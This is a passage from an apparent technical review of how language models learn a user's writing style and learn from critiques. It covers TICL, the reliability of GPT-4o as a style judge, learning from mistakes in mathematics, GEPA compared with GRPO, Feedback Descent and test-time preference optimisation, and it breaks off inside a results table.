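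That is closer to the student's tone, but almost any casual writer might put it that way. A general shift from formal to informal English would change the vocabulary in the same ways, and would help with most of the students. It would help much less with journalists, whose articles are already formal, and TICL's gains over few-shot prompting against the real journalists were small. The word counts don't show whether TICL made a general shift of this kind or learned what is particular to one person.

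### How well GPT-4o judges style

All of these results depend on GPT-4o's judgments. When Cho and colleagues tested possible judges, GPT-4o correctly identified which of two texts a student had written 89.5% of the time, even though both texts answered the same question. Across 40 journalists, it was right 80.5% of the time. The wrong option in that test was the article by another journalist that was most similar in topic, so the topic was little help in choosing between them. Asking GPT-4o to score one text at a time from 1 to 5 worked far worse, because most texts got the same score.

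The judge's accuracy varied between writers, from 58% to 100%. Cho and colleagues suspected that some people write less consistently than others, and kept only the ten writers from each collection whom the judge recognised best. For those twenty, its accuracy was about 97%. Part of that rise is luck, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the writers and calculate the new figure.

The selection makes the verdicts more reliable but the task easier. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six recent models to imitate 100 product reviewers and found that the best predictor of success was how consistent a reviewer's own texts were. People whose style varies with the recipient would probably get less from TICL than these twenty writers did.

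Three human annotators did the same test on 100 of the student comparisons and were right 85.4% of the time. Cho and colleagues cited this result and earlier research as reasons not to use human judges for TICL's outputs. But the 4-point gap is small for a sample of 100, and recognising another person's work is a different skill from recognising a good imitation.

Judging imitations is also much harder for models. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic judges on three tasks across eight kinds of writing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 96.1% when the wrong candidate was by another author and of another kind, such as a song lyric instead of an email, and 80.7% when both candidates were of the same kind. In the third task, a model had written both candidates for the same request, one with a sample of the user's writing in its prompt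 and one without. GPT-4.1 picked the personalised text only 67.8% of the time. A simple count of shared words and phrases scored 63.1%, which was not significantly worse. Some of the personalised texts may have missed the user's style, so picking the other candidate was not necessarily a mistake each time.

If a judge is right 68% of the time and its mistakes are random, no method can win more than 68% of its comparisons, even if it is better every time. Random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, so they tend to hide differences rather than create them. TICL won 91.5% of its comparisons with DITTO, far above that limit, so the judge's choices must have depended on something easier to detect than fine points of style. The obvious candidate is the difference in fluency between Claude and a fine-tuned Mistral.

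Bias is a bigger worry in the comparison with few-shot prompting. The prompts for critiquing and judging list the same eight features, from length to diction, so the model corrects its drafts against the judge's criteria. The few-shot prompt also included an instruction to attend to style, which makes the comparison fairer, but only TICL applied the list to particular faults. An LLM judge also chose among the versions of TICL's prompt. Some of the measured gain could come from fitting the judge's criteria, and a user who cares about humour or warmth might not notice that part of the gain.

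The win rates against the real writers are also hard to interpret because the judge compared both candidates with texts that were in the model's prompt. A model can make its output closely resemble those texts, whereas a person writing something new has no reason to. This may be why Claude's win rate exceeded 50%, which taken literally means that the judge more often than not found the imitation more typical of the writer than the writer's own work.

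The amount of text the judge sees also affects these figures. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on student texts rose from 78.1% with one sample to 89.5% with five. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Abbas gave GPT-4o one 500-word passage and two continuations, one by the author and one by a model. GPT-4o identified the author's continuation 84.7% of the time when the imitator was a Llama model, but only 67.7% when the imitator was GPT-4o. It therefore chose GPT-4o's imitations, written with an ordinary prompt, over the author's text in about 32% of comparisons, roughly the rate that TICL achieved with GPT-4o under a better-informed judge. Any bias towards its own prose would have favoured GPT-4o over Claude in the TICL tests, so such bias cannot explain Claude's lead.

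Prompted imitation looks much worse on other measures. Gupta and Ishihara used a network trained to place texts by the same author close together, and counted an imitation as successful if it fell within the distance typical of one author's texts. With three reviews in the prompt, five of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in at most 3% of cases. Detailed written guidance on style made little difference for most models. Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5%, but largely by copying. Under each type of prompt, its texts repeated about 700 sentences word for word from the reviews, compared with 58 repeated between sets of reviews by the same people. TICL also puts the user's texts in the prompt, and Cho and colleagues report no check for copying.

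A single score can miss such problems. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) combines four measures: whether a classifier identifies the right author, whether a second model classifies two texts as sharing an author, how much the text differs from the author's usual style, and whether a detector labels the text as machine-written. Jangra and colleagues also recommend combining measures, although their best combination was not significantly more accurate than GPT-4.1 alone.

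Automatic measures can also differ from the judgments of the people a tool is meant to serve. In Gröner and Chiou (2026), *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, 30 people rated and edited summaries for a given audience. The similarity between a summary and its edited version correlated only weakly with the person's rating of the original, at 0.37. When GPT-4o simulated the participants, its edited versions for children were nearly twice as long as those people wrote.

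In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit a model's drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. By an automatic measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own. But the participants thought the edited texts represented their style just as well as texts they had written unaided. They may have been generous because they had edited the texts themselves, but for a personal email the sender's opinion matters more than an automatic measure. Cho and colleagues worked from archived texts and did not ask any of the twenty writers what they thought of the imitations.

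## Whether a written explanation adds anything to the right and wrong answers

Most of TICL's gain over few-shot prompting disappeared when Cho and colleagues removed the critiques. But in a similar experiment in mathematics, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025, *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*) found that models usually did better when they saw wrong and correct answers side by side without an explanation of the mistake than with one.

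### Earlier work on lessons from mistakes

Two projects from 2024 had already shown models the correct answers and asked them to explain their own mistakes. One of them, *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024), introduced a method called LEAP, which started from three to six solved examples of a task. The model attempted each example 15 times. Whenever it got one wrong, it compared its attempt with the correct solution and wrote a principle for avoiding the mistake, such as rounding numbers only at the end of a calculation. Later prompts contained the principles and the solved examples, but not the wrong attempts. LEAP therefore used critiques without the failed drafts, which Cho and colleagues did not try with TICL.

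The results varied a lot with the task and the model. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 7.5 points on DROP, a set of reading questions that involve arithmetic. GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.2 points on DROP, and lost 3.4 points when it first condensed its principles into about five. On two sets of mathematics problems, the effect across four models ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1 point. Gemini Pro lost more than 4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The researchers thought Gemini Pro's principles were correct but too closely tied to the examples. Open models wrote useful principles but did not follow them, much as the smaller models failed to use TICL's prompts.

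The second project, *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024), built CoTErrorSet, a collection of more than half a million questions with wrong answers by Google's PaLM 2. The model also explained each mistake after being shown the reference answer. PaLM 2 then answered new questions and compared each answer with some past mistakes. If it identified a similar mistake, it answered again. With eight examples in the prompt, this raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on four sets of questions. But the method gives the model a second attempt as well as the past mistakes, so the explanations may account for little of the improvement.

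Some of those explanations contained little useful information. One question asks which meridian crosses Europe, Africa, Asia and several other regions. PaLM 2 had answered "the 180th". The reference answer is the Cimarron meridian, which is also wrong, since that is a surveyors' line in Oklahoma. PaLM 2's explanation included the correct fact that the 180th meridian runs mainly through the Pacific, but nothing about the error in the reference answer. Most of the text was about the importance of checking facts.

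### Wrong answers with and without a critique

Neither project separated the effect of seeing a mistake from the effect of reading an explanation of it. Alazraki and colleagues separated the two by putting eight solved problems in the prompt in one of three formats. The table shows shortened versions of the parts for one problem.

| Part | Text | Formats that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Bill buys 50 donuts and eats 2. The secretary takes 4. Coworkers steal half of the rest. How many are left? | All three |
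| Wrong answer | (1) Bill eats 2. (2) The secretary takes 4. (3) The coworkers steal 25. (4) 23 are left. | Wrong and correct; wrong and correct with critique |
| Critique | The error is in line 2. The coworkers steal half of the remaining 44, not half of the original 50. | Wrong and correct with critique |
| Correct answer | 50 − 2 = 48. 48 − 4 = 44. Half of 44 is 22, so 22 are left. | All three |

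GPT-4 wrote the critiques (the paper calls them rationales) after seeing both answers. This critique identifies the main mistake but puts it in the wrong line, since the coworkers appear in line 3. It also misses a second mistake: 50 − 2 − 4 − 25 is 19, not 23.

The researchers tested seven models: four versions of Cohere's Command R, Llama 3 70B, WizardLM and Amazon's Titan Text Express. The problems came from four collections, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. On each collection, the models solved new problems, corrected wrong answers, and judged whether an answer was right. On one, they also judged single steps. This gives 91 combinations of model, collection and task. Prompts with wrong and correct answers but no critiques did better than the same prompts with critiques in 88% of the combinations, and better than prompts with only correct answers in 85%.

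| Task | Average lead over correct answers alone | Average lead over the prompt with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a new problem | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Correcting a wrong answer | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Judging a whole answer | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Judging one step | 3.7 | 0.5 |

The leads are in points out of 100. The first two rows report accuracy, and the other two report the F1 score, which penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms.

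Most of these leads are small, and the largest depends heavily on one model. The August 2024 version of Command R accounts for a third of the total difference that critiques made to judging whole answers. On one collection, it scored 70.4 without critiques and 37.9 with them. The 91 combinations are also far from independent, since four of the seven models belong to the same family. Seeing mistakes helped the models, and adding critiques took away some of that benefit. Compared with seeing only correct answers, models given critiques were still about 2 points better at correcting answers and 3 points better at judging steps, and about equal on the other two tasks.

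A wrong answer makes the prompt longer, which might help in itself. To check this, the researchers compared the eight pairs of wrong and correct answers with fourteen correct examples of about the same total length. The pairs still gave better results in more than 80% of cases, although the fourteen examples covered six more problems. In an earlier experiment, Command R+ corrected 51.6% of wrong answers to school arithmetic problems when each example problem in the prompt had two correct answers, and 63.0% when each had one wrong and one correct answer. Neither experiment replaced the critiques with other text, so the harm from the critiques could come partly from the extra length.

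Models seemed able to infer much of what the critiques contained without seeing them. Before judging an answer, each model had to explain its verdict in writing. Four annotators, who did not know which prompt the model had been given, scored 300 of these explanations as poor (0), fair (1) or good (2). The average score was 0.68 when the prompt contained only correct answers, 0.98 when it contained wrong and correct answers, and 1.01 when it included critiques.

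One of the answers to be judged, for a problem about the number of fish in an aquarium, only defined x as that number. Prompted with only correct examples, a model approved this answer and credited it with a result of 14, a number that appears nowhere in it. With either of the other prompts, the model identified the answer as unfinished. Still, an average near 1 means "fair", so the paper's description of such explanations as high in quality is generous.

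Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the critiques hurt because models copied them. When the prompt included critiques, the models' explanations shared more two-word sequences with the samples, with a similarity score of 0.152 compared with 0.093 without critiques. Every sample critique follows a wrong answer and names a mistake in it, so a model that copies this pattern may report mistakes in correct answers too. This would fit the large gap on judging whole answers.

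### Why style and mathematics might differ

The age of the models does not explain why critiques helped in TICL and hurt here, because both studies used mainly models from 2024. Critiques may distract stronger models a little less. At solving new problems, the two best models, Llama 3 70B and WizardLM, gained only 0.4 and 0.9 points from leaving out the critiques, while the four Command models gained 1.9 to 3.3. But Titan, by far the weakest, also gained only 0.9.

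It also does not seem to matter much which model writes the critique. GPT-4 wrote the critiques for the mathematics problems, whereas in TICL each model criticised its own drafts. But when Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude criticise each other's drafts, the results hardly changed. In LEAP, the models wrote their own principles and still gained almost nothing in mathematics.

A more plausible reason is that the mistakes came from other models. Alazraki and colleagues took most of the wrong answers from older or smaller Llama models. A critique of a mistake that Llama 3 70B would never make takes up space in the prompt without helping, and TICL also did badly when a model used a prompt built from another model's failures. But the borrowed wrong answers were useful without critiques, and LEAP's principles were no more useful in mathematics even though they came from each model's own mistakes.

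Whether a written explanation helps probably depends mostly on the kind of task. In the donut problem, the two solutions agree until the coworkers take their share, so a model can easily find where they differ. The lesson, to take half of what remains, doesn't help with a problem about slices of bread. Two emails can differ in every sentence, and many of the differences concern the subject of the email. A critique picks out the differences that are likely to come up again, such as a missing greeting. This would also fit LEAP's results with GPT-4, which improved more on reading questions than on mathematics, although that larger gain did not carry over to GPT-4 Turbo. Alazraki and colleagues tested only mathematics and Cho and colleagues only style, so neither paper can show whether the kind of task makes the difference.

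The scoring also differed. A program can check the answer to a math problem against the correct number, whereas TICL's judge used the same criteria as the critiques.

Gröner and Chiou tested raw examples and written lessons separately in their study of edited summaries. One prompt contained the user's last five pairs of original and edited summaries. The other contained only a list of preferences that GPT-4o had inferred from the user's edits. With simulated users, the two prompts worked about equally well for three of the four audiences, and the pairs did worse for the fourth. With real people, only the list led to summaries that needed significantly less editing by the end.

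That result comes from only eight people, who mostly cut sentences and did little rephrasing, and the researchers hesitate to call the list better. Some of the inferred preferences were also too vague to use. GPT-4o wrote that a user had shortened a summary "significantly" but gave no lengths, and later summaries did not get shorter. No prompt combined the pairs with the list, so the study cannot show what written lessons add to examples.

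### Whether models use the content of a critique

A critique can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't use the information in it. One way to test whether the model uses this information is to change it and see whether the output changes.

The content of a critique matters when the model is about to retry the same problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, collected the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model still failed after reinforcement learning. The model then solved 7.1% of them when told only that its answer was incorrect, 6.9% when also given the correct final answer, and 55.4% when given a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a much stronger model, so its critiques could have supplied mathematics that the smaller model lacked.

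Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, found a similar difference when models had up to ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer and, where available, the full solution, then explained the model's mistake. A filter hid the final answer in the explanation. Three Llama models each solved eight to ten more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 with these explanations than when told only that their answers were wrong. Explanations that the models wrote themselves, also with access to the correct answer, generally helped less than GPT-4.1 mini's.

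Even so, all the models fell short of what the feedback should have made possible. The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed after ten attempts. Depending on the test, it classified 63% to 100% of them as failures to apply clear and accurate feedback. The researchers found no cause in the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps.

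In TICL, the model has to apply a critique to a different task, and evidence from other systems that do this is less encouraging. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reread complete records of successful attempts at earlier tasks, short written lessons from earlier tasks, or both before starting a new one. The researchers emptied the lessons, damaged them, replaced them with strings of symbols, or swapped in irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."

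Changing the written lessons usually made little difference, while changing the complete records often hurt performance badly. On simulated household tasks, the success rate of an agent system running on GPT-5.2 fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps in records of its own earlier attempts. With a large Qwen model, the same system succeeded in 78.4% of tasks when given real lessons and 77.6% when symbols replaced them. Changing the lessons had similarly little effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

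In a system that stores lessons but no complete records, removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with symbols or irrelevant text had little effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may respond to the presence of text rather than its meaning.

Some of these tests were too weak to show that an agent ignores its lessons. In the published example of damaged lessons, the researchers replaced a few words with error markers, so an agent could still have read and followed most of the advice. Several tests also used only 100 tasks, so chance alone would typically move a success rate near 50% by about 5 points. The lessons were often vague, such as advice to refine a search if the results were unhelpful. A capable model hardly needs that advice, but it can't know that a particular user never signs off with "Best wishes" unless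 it is told.

Agents did sometimes act on a lesson, with bad results. In one task, the agent had to work out how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. It followed a stored lesson not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and answered $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened the order and found the correct figure, $365.42.

For TICL, the best evidence that it matters what the critiques say is that both models did worse with each other's finished prompts than with their own. But swapping prompts changed both the failed drafts and the critiques. A more direct test would be to keep the drafts and replace only the critiques with ones written for a different user.

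A critique can also help when it is wrong. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve a prompt by comparing its answers with the correct ones, writing feedback, and revising the prompt. They then repeated the process with false answers instead of correct ones. The resulting prompts were not significantly worse on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. The main tests had about an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly produced general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short, which does not depend on any particular question's answer.

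One especially successful prompt can be traced to a false critique. In the logic puzzles, the solver has to work out who is lying, and sometimes the right answer is "unknown". A critic model without access to the correct answers wrongly stated that one such puzzle had a definite solution. Over the next steps, this critique developed into an instruction never to accept "unknown" too early, because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That is untrue, but Claude had been answering "unknown" too often, and its accuracy rose. More accurate feedback led to milder advice to try several approaches first, which Claude often failed to follow.

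## Critiques compared with reinforcement learning and preference training on benchmarks

Prompt optimization, which Melcer and colleagues studied, produces general instructions without the failed drafts and critiques that a TICL prompt contains. When a program can score a model's outputs, developers can also use the scores to train the model's weights and compare the two approaches directly.

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared their method of rewriting prompts with reinforcement learning on six tasks. Their method did better on five.

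### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) improves the prompts of systems that may call a language model several times. One test system answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. It searches, summarises the results, writes a second search query and eventually answers, with a separate prompt for each stage. The prompt for the second query was at first just "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

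The method keeps a pool of prompts, which at the start contains only the original, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the system with it on three training tasks, keeping a record of the model's reasoning and searches.
3. Score each attempt and collect written feedback from the scoring program. For the Wikipedia questions, this feedback names the relevant articles that the system has not yet found.
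4. Show a model the prompt, the attempts, the scores and the feedback. Have it diagnose the failures and rewrite the prompt for one stage.
5. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard it if the score does not improve.
6. Otherwise, score it on a separate set of validation tasks and add it to the pool.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, with its score. When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation tasks.

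The final prompt for the second query was more than a page long. It told the model to look for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model was to search for something like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The instructions call for this kind of specific knowledge in step 4 because the model may not have it for the next task.

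In step 1, GEPA picks at random among the prompts that have the best score on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on more tasks. If it always picked the prompt with the best average, the search could use its whole budget on variations of one early success. Suppose prompt A leads on three tasks, B on one and C on none. GEPA ignores C and picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. B may have a poor average but contain a lesson that A lacks. On four of the tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12 points, compared with 6 points when the search always developed the best prompt.

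### The comparison with GRPO

The comparison used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes 12 attempts at each task, and a metric scores each one. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. If 3 of the 12 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 12 get the same score, the model learns nothing from the group.

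| Task | Written feedback for GEPA | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: answer questions from several articles | Articles still to find | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer: find the articles needed to check a claim | Articles found and still to find | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA: consult an outside model without revealing private data | Separate scores for quality and leaks | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
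| IFBench: follow precise constraints on an answer | Constraints met and missed | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math: mathematics problems | Not described | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | Not described | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA's average was about 6 points higher than GRPO's. The paper's abstract reports an advantage of "up to 20%", which roughly matches GEPA's 19-point lead on HotpotQA. On LiveBench-Math, the two differed by less than one problem out of about 123. GRPO won on AIME by nine correct answers out of 150, but that test has only 30 problems, each attempted five times.

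GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task. The claim that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where it found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But a developer can't know which prompt is best until the search is over, and the whole search on IFBench took 3,593 rollouts. Across the six tasks, GEPA's full search took between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, which is 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO. IFBench is also an odd benchmark for comparing speed, since GRPO finished below the untrained model there. GEPA used most of its rollouts only to choose between prompts. It found its best prompts after 79 to 737 rollouts on training tasks, which are the rollouts that provide feedback.

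The GRPO runs were small. Each of the 500 training steps used four tasks with 12 attempts at each, for a total of 24,000 attempts, or rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands. It is also unclear how often the weights changed. The published settings accumulate gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights, over 20 steps before each update. The weights changed only 25 times if these are the same 500 steps, or 1,200 times if a step here means one rollout. On HotpotQA, GRPO improved the score by one point, so it had barely begun to learn the task.

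GRPO also trained only an adapter, but that was probably not the main problem. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer. They also tried several learning rates and other settings by hand.

The two methods also received different information. When the system misses an article on HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback names the article for the reflecting model, while GRPO gets only a lower score. GEPA's two largest leads were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the feedback names missing articles. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that a richer critique may help whether it is used to change the prompt or the weights. The results therefore show that a prompt built from detailed feedback can beat a short training run that uses only scores, but they don't show how training would do with the same feedback.

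GEPA also works with models whose weights are not public. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, for a total of $86. Prompts written for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points. TICL's prompts did not transfer between models, probably because they list one model's faults, whereas much of a GEPA prompt describes the task, which is the same for every model.

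### Later tests of GEPA

Other researchers have since run GEPA on new tasks, mostly to compare it with newer prompt optimizers. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a single GEPA run raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. A handwritten prompt gained 2 points, which was not significant. Some of GEPA's gain came from formatting, because the new prompt told the model to output only the final answer in a box and to use exact values instead of decimals. Answers that had nearly matched the reference then matched it.

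*ESPO* (2026) describes a test that started from deliberately bad prompts, which scored an average of 31.1% on seven datasets. GEPA reached 70.9% over three runs, and the paper's own method reached 74.7%. On a tweet task, GEPA's prompt had collected redundant rules and was 1.7 times as long as the prompt from the paper's method. GEPA adds a prompt only if it improves the score on three tasks, and a useless rule can easily pass that check alongside a useful one.

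On some tasks GEPA improved scores little or not at all. In *p1* (2026), its scores on reasoning benchmarks stayed close to the base model's. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions as often as human respondents do. After about 8,000 scored attempts, GEPA had not found an instruction better than the original. The metric recorded only whether the model's approval or disapproval matched a person's, which is much less informative than the name of a missing article.

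GEPA can also narrow a model's behaviour. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B playing noughts and crosses. The model became somewhat stronger, but its 200 games against one opponent included only 6 distinct ones, down from 96. The researchers concluded that further improvement would require changing the weights.

Few of these tests included GRPO. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Chang and Chen's *Naive Prompt Optimization* (2026) found a simpler prompt search competitive with GRPO, though GRPO did better on some tasks. That fits the original results, including GRPO's lead on AIME. A few sentences in a prompt can tell a model to search for the wider region, but they probably can't make it much better at algebra.

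*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compares its method with both GEPA and preference fine-tuning. The method also rewrites prompts after reflecting on errors, but it first builds a pool of 100 prompts using tests on only a few questions, then validates just 20 of them. Zhou and Cheng tested two ways of choosing the 20, on five benchmarks with two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. One of the two versions scored highest in seven of the ten combinations of benchmark and model. This count overstates the method's advantage, because entering two versions gave it two chances to win each combination.

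Prompt search is also sensitive to its settings. GEPA has an optional step that merges two successful prompts by taking different stages from each. Merging helped GPT-4.1 mini but reduced Qwen3-8B's score on IFBench from 38.6 to 28.2, well below the original prompt's score. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried nine configurations in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* and found that merging could help both models with suitable settings. Developers can also combine prompt search with training. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), GEPA rewrites the prompts after every six steps of GRPO.

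### Keeping the reason beside the verdict

GEPA scores each attempt separately. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) instead compares two outputs at a time, as preference training does, but also keeps the reason for each verdict. The method stores the best version of a text so far and has a model propose a new one. An evaluator picks the better of the two and gives a reason. If the new version wins, it replaces the old one. Either way, the prompt for the next proposal includes this reason and all the earlier ones.

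In one test, models drew a unicorn by writing SVG, a text format for images. An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, compared the drawings and explained its choices with comments such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body". It judged each pair in both orders, and a drawing won only if both verdicts favored it. After five rounds, the drawings won at least half of their comparisons with drawings the same models had made directly from the judge's criteria, and usually won nearly all of them.

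Lee and colleagues optimized prompts using the metrics and systems from the GEPA paper. They sorted the training examples by whether only the old prompt succeeded, only the new one, both or neither. A model then suggested what the examples in each group had in common, and a statistical test removed suggestions that did not fit the data. The remaining suggestions became the reason. The table gives scores on the four tasks they tested.

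| Task | Qwen3-8B: GRPO | Qwen3-8B: GEPA | Qwen3-8B: Feedback Descent | GPT-4.1 mini: GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini: Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 43.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| IFBench | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.8 | 52.7 | 54.6 |
| HoVer | 38.7 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 51.7 | 57.7 |
| PUPA | 86.7 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 94.5 | 85.7 |

Feedback Descent and GEPA score about the same, averaging 62.4 and 61.3 with Qwen3-8B, and 66.6 and 67.0 with GPT-4.1 mini. *PrefPO* (2026), whose method also rewrites prompts using pairwise preferences, reports a similar result, with an average of 0.875 on nine tasks compared with 0.870 for GEPA.

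Lee and colleagues copied the table's GRPO and GEPA figures from the GEPA paper, so the table adds no new evidence about GRPO, and any weakness in the original GRPO runs carries over. The four tasks also leave out AIME, where GRPO had won. The paper describes the rollout budgets as matched, but GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, several times as many as GEPA.

A search for molecules gives better evidence that the reasons themselves help. The molecules had to bind strongly to one of six proteins and resemble usable drugs, and a docking program, which simulates how a molecule fits a protein, evaluated each one. The written feedback included chemical properties, docking details and similar known compounds. The average score was 9.91 with this feedback and 8.17 when the model learned only whether each new molecule was better. Generating many molecules and keeping the best gave 8.13, so the verdicts alone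 added almost nothing. REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method designed for molecules, scored 8.90.

When Lee and colleagues shuffled the reasons between molecules, the score fell to 7.81. The content of the feedback therefore mattered in this test, unlike in the agent experiments, where strings of symbols worked about as well as real lessons. This is probably because the docking results contained measurements that the model could not have guessed.

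The method may tolerate wrong feedback less well than the paper suggests. In tests on three proteins, Lee and colleagues describe a graceful decline as more of the reasons were shuffled. But for one protein, shuffling a quarter of the reasons cut the score from 10.19 to 8.16, below the 8.63 the model reached with no feedback. For two proteins, shuffling half did less harm than shuffling a quarter, so chance probably had a large effect on these figures.

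### Why a direction could help

Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why reasons should speed up the search. A verdict shows only whether the last change was an improvement, but a reason can suggest which change to make next. In the argument, a text is a point z in a space with many dimensions, and r(z) is its quality. Each critique gives a direction to move in. On average, this direction is α times the gradient of r, which is the direction of steepest improvement. The random error around that average has a variance of at most σ² times the squared length of the gradient. With a suitable step size, the expected gap between the current text and the best possible text z* then shrinks at every step:

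$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(z^\star) - r(z_{t+1})\big] \le \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{L}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}\right)\big[r(z^\star) - r(z_t)\big]$$

L limits how sharply the gradient can change, and μ sets how steep the slope must be at a given distance below the best quality. If μ/L is 0.1, α is 1 and σ² is 3, each step closes at least 2.5% of the remaining gap on average, and about 180 steps reduce it a hundredfold. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, d. If the search instead tries N random points and keeps the best, the gap shrinks only in proportion to N^(−2/d). With 20 dimensions, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many tries.

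The assumptions are very strong. Quality has to vary smoothly, with no mediocre peaks where the search could get stuck, and the critiques have to point toward better outputs on average. If a critic consistently misjudges the task, more critiques won't correct the error. Prompts and molecules also don't form a smooth space. Lee and colleagues present the result as motivation and do not claim a guarantee for real text.

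The advantage also shrinks if each critique covers only one aspect of the text. For example, "Cut the greeting" leaves the rest of the email for later rounds. In the paper's analysis of this case, the number of critiques needed grows in proportion to d. This is still far better than random search, but the argument does not cover DPO and GRPO, which use the texts and their labels or scores to calculate a gradient for the weights instead of searching at random.

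### How much information a preference carries

Lee and colleagues write that a preference conveys "at most a single bit per pair". A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The limit is correct for the preference label, because the label answers a yes-or-no question. If one answer was already 90% likely, the label carries only about half a bit.

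However, the training example also contains both texts, and the DPO loss depends on the probability of every word in them. DITTO always labels the user's text as better than any draft, so the label on those pairs carries no information. The model learns about the user from the seven texts instead.

The one-bit limit matters more when the model wrote both texts, because it could already produce either one and the label is the only new information. For example, the 500 labels that gave Shaikh and colleagues no improvement carried at most 500 bits about the person's taste. GRPO has the same limit because the model writes all 12 attempts and receives only their scores.

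If a model sees only two of its own outputs and the verdict on them, its explanation of the verdict adds no outside information. The explanation can still help by drawing on what the model already knows about good answers. GEPA's missing articles and the docking measurements do add information from outside the model.

### Critiques written while answering

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested critiques whose only outside information comes from a reward model's scores. The method, TPO, starts from scratch with each request. The model writes five answers, and the reward model scores them. The model then writes a critique explaining why the best answer is better than the worst, turns the critique into suggestions, and uses them to write five new answers. The next round compares the best and worst of all the answers so far. After two rounds, TPO returns the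 highest-scoring of the 15 answers.

In one example, a user asks for good universities for studying robotics. The worst answer names only MIT, and the best lists five universities. The critique praises the longer list and suggests adding details about programmes and staff. The reward model picks the best and worst of five answers. There are 20 possible pairs, so its choice conveys at most 4.3 bits in the first round, and everything else in the critique comes from the model that wrote it.

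Li and colleagues trained a DPO model for comparison. They used the same reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 64,000 requests. Both methods started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The table also includes Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's preference-trained version.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | MATH-500 accuracy |
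|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
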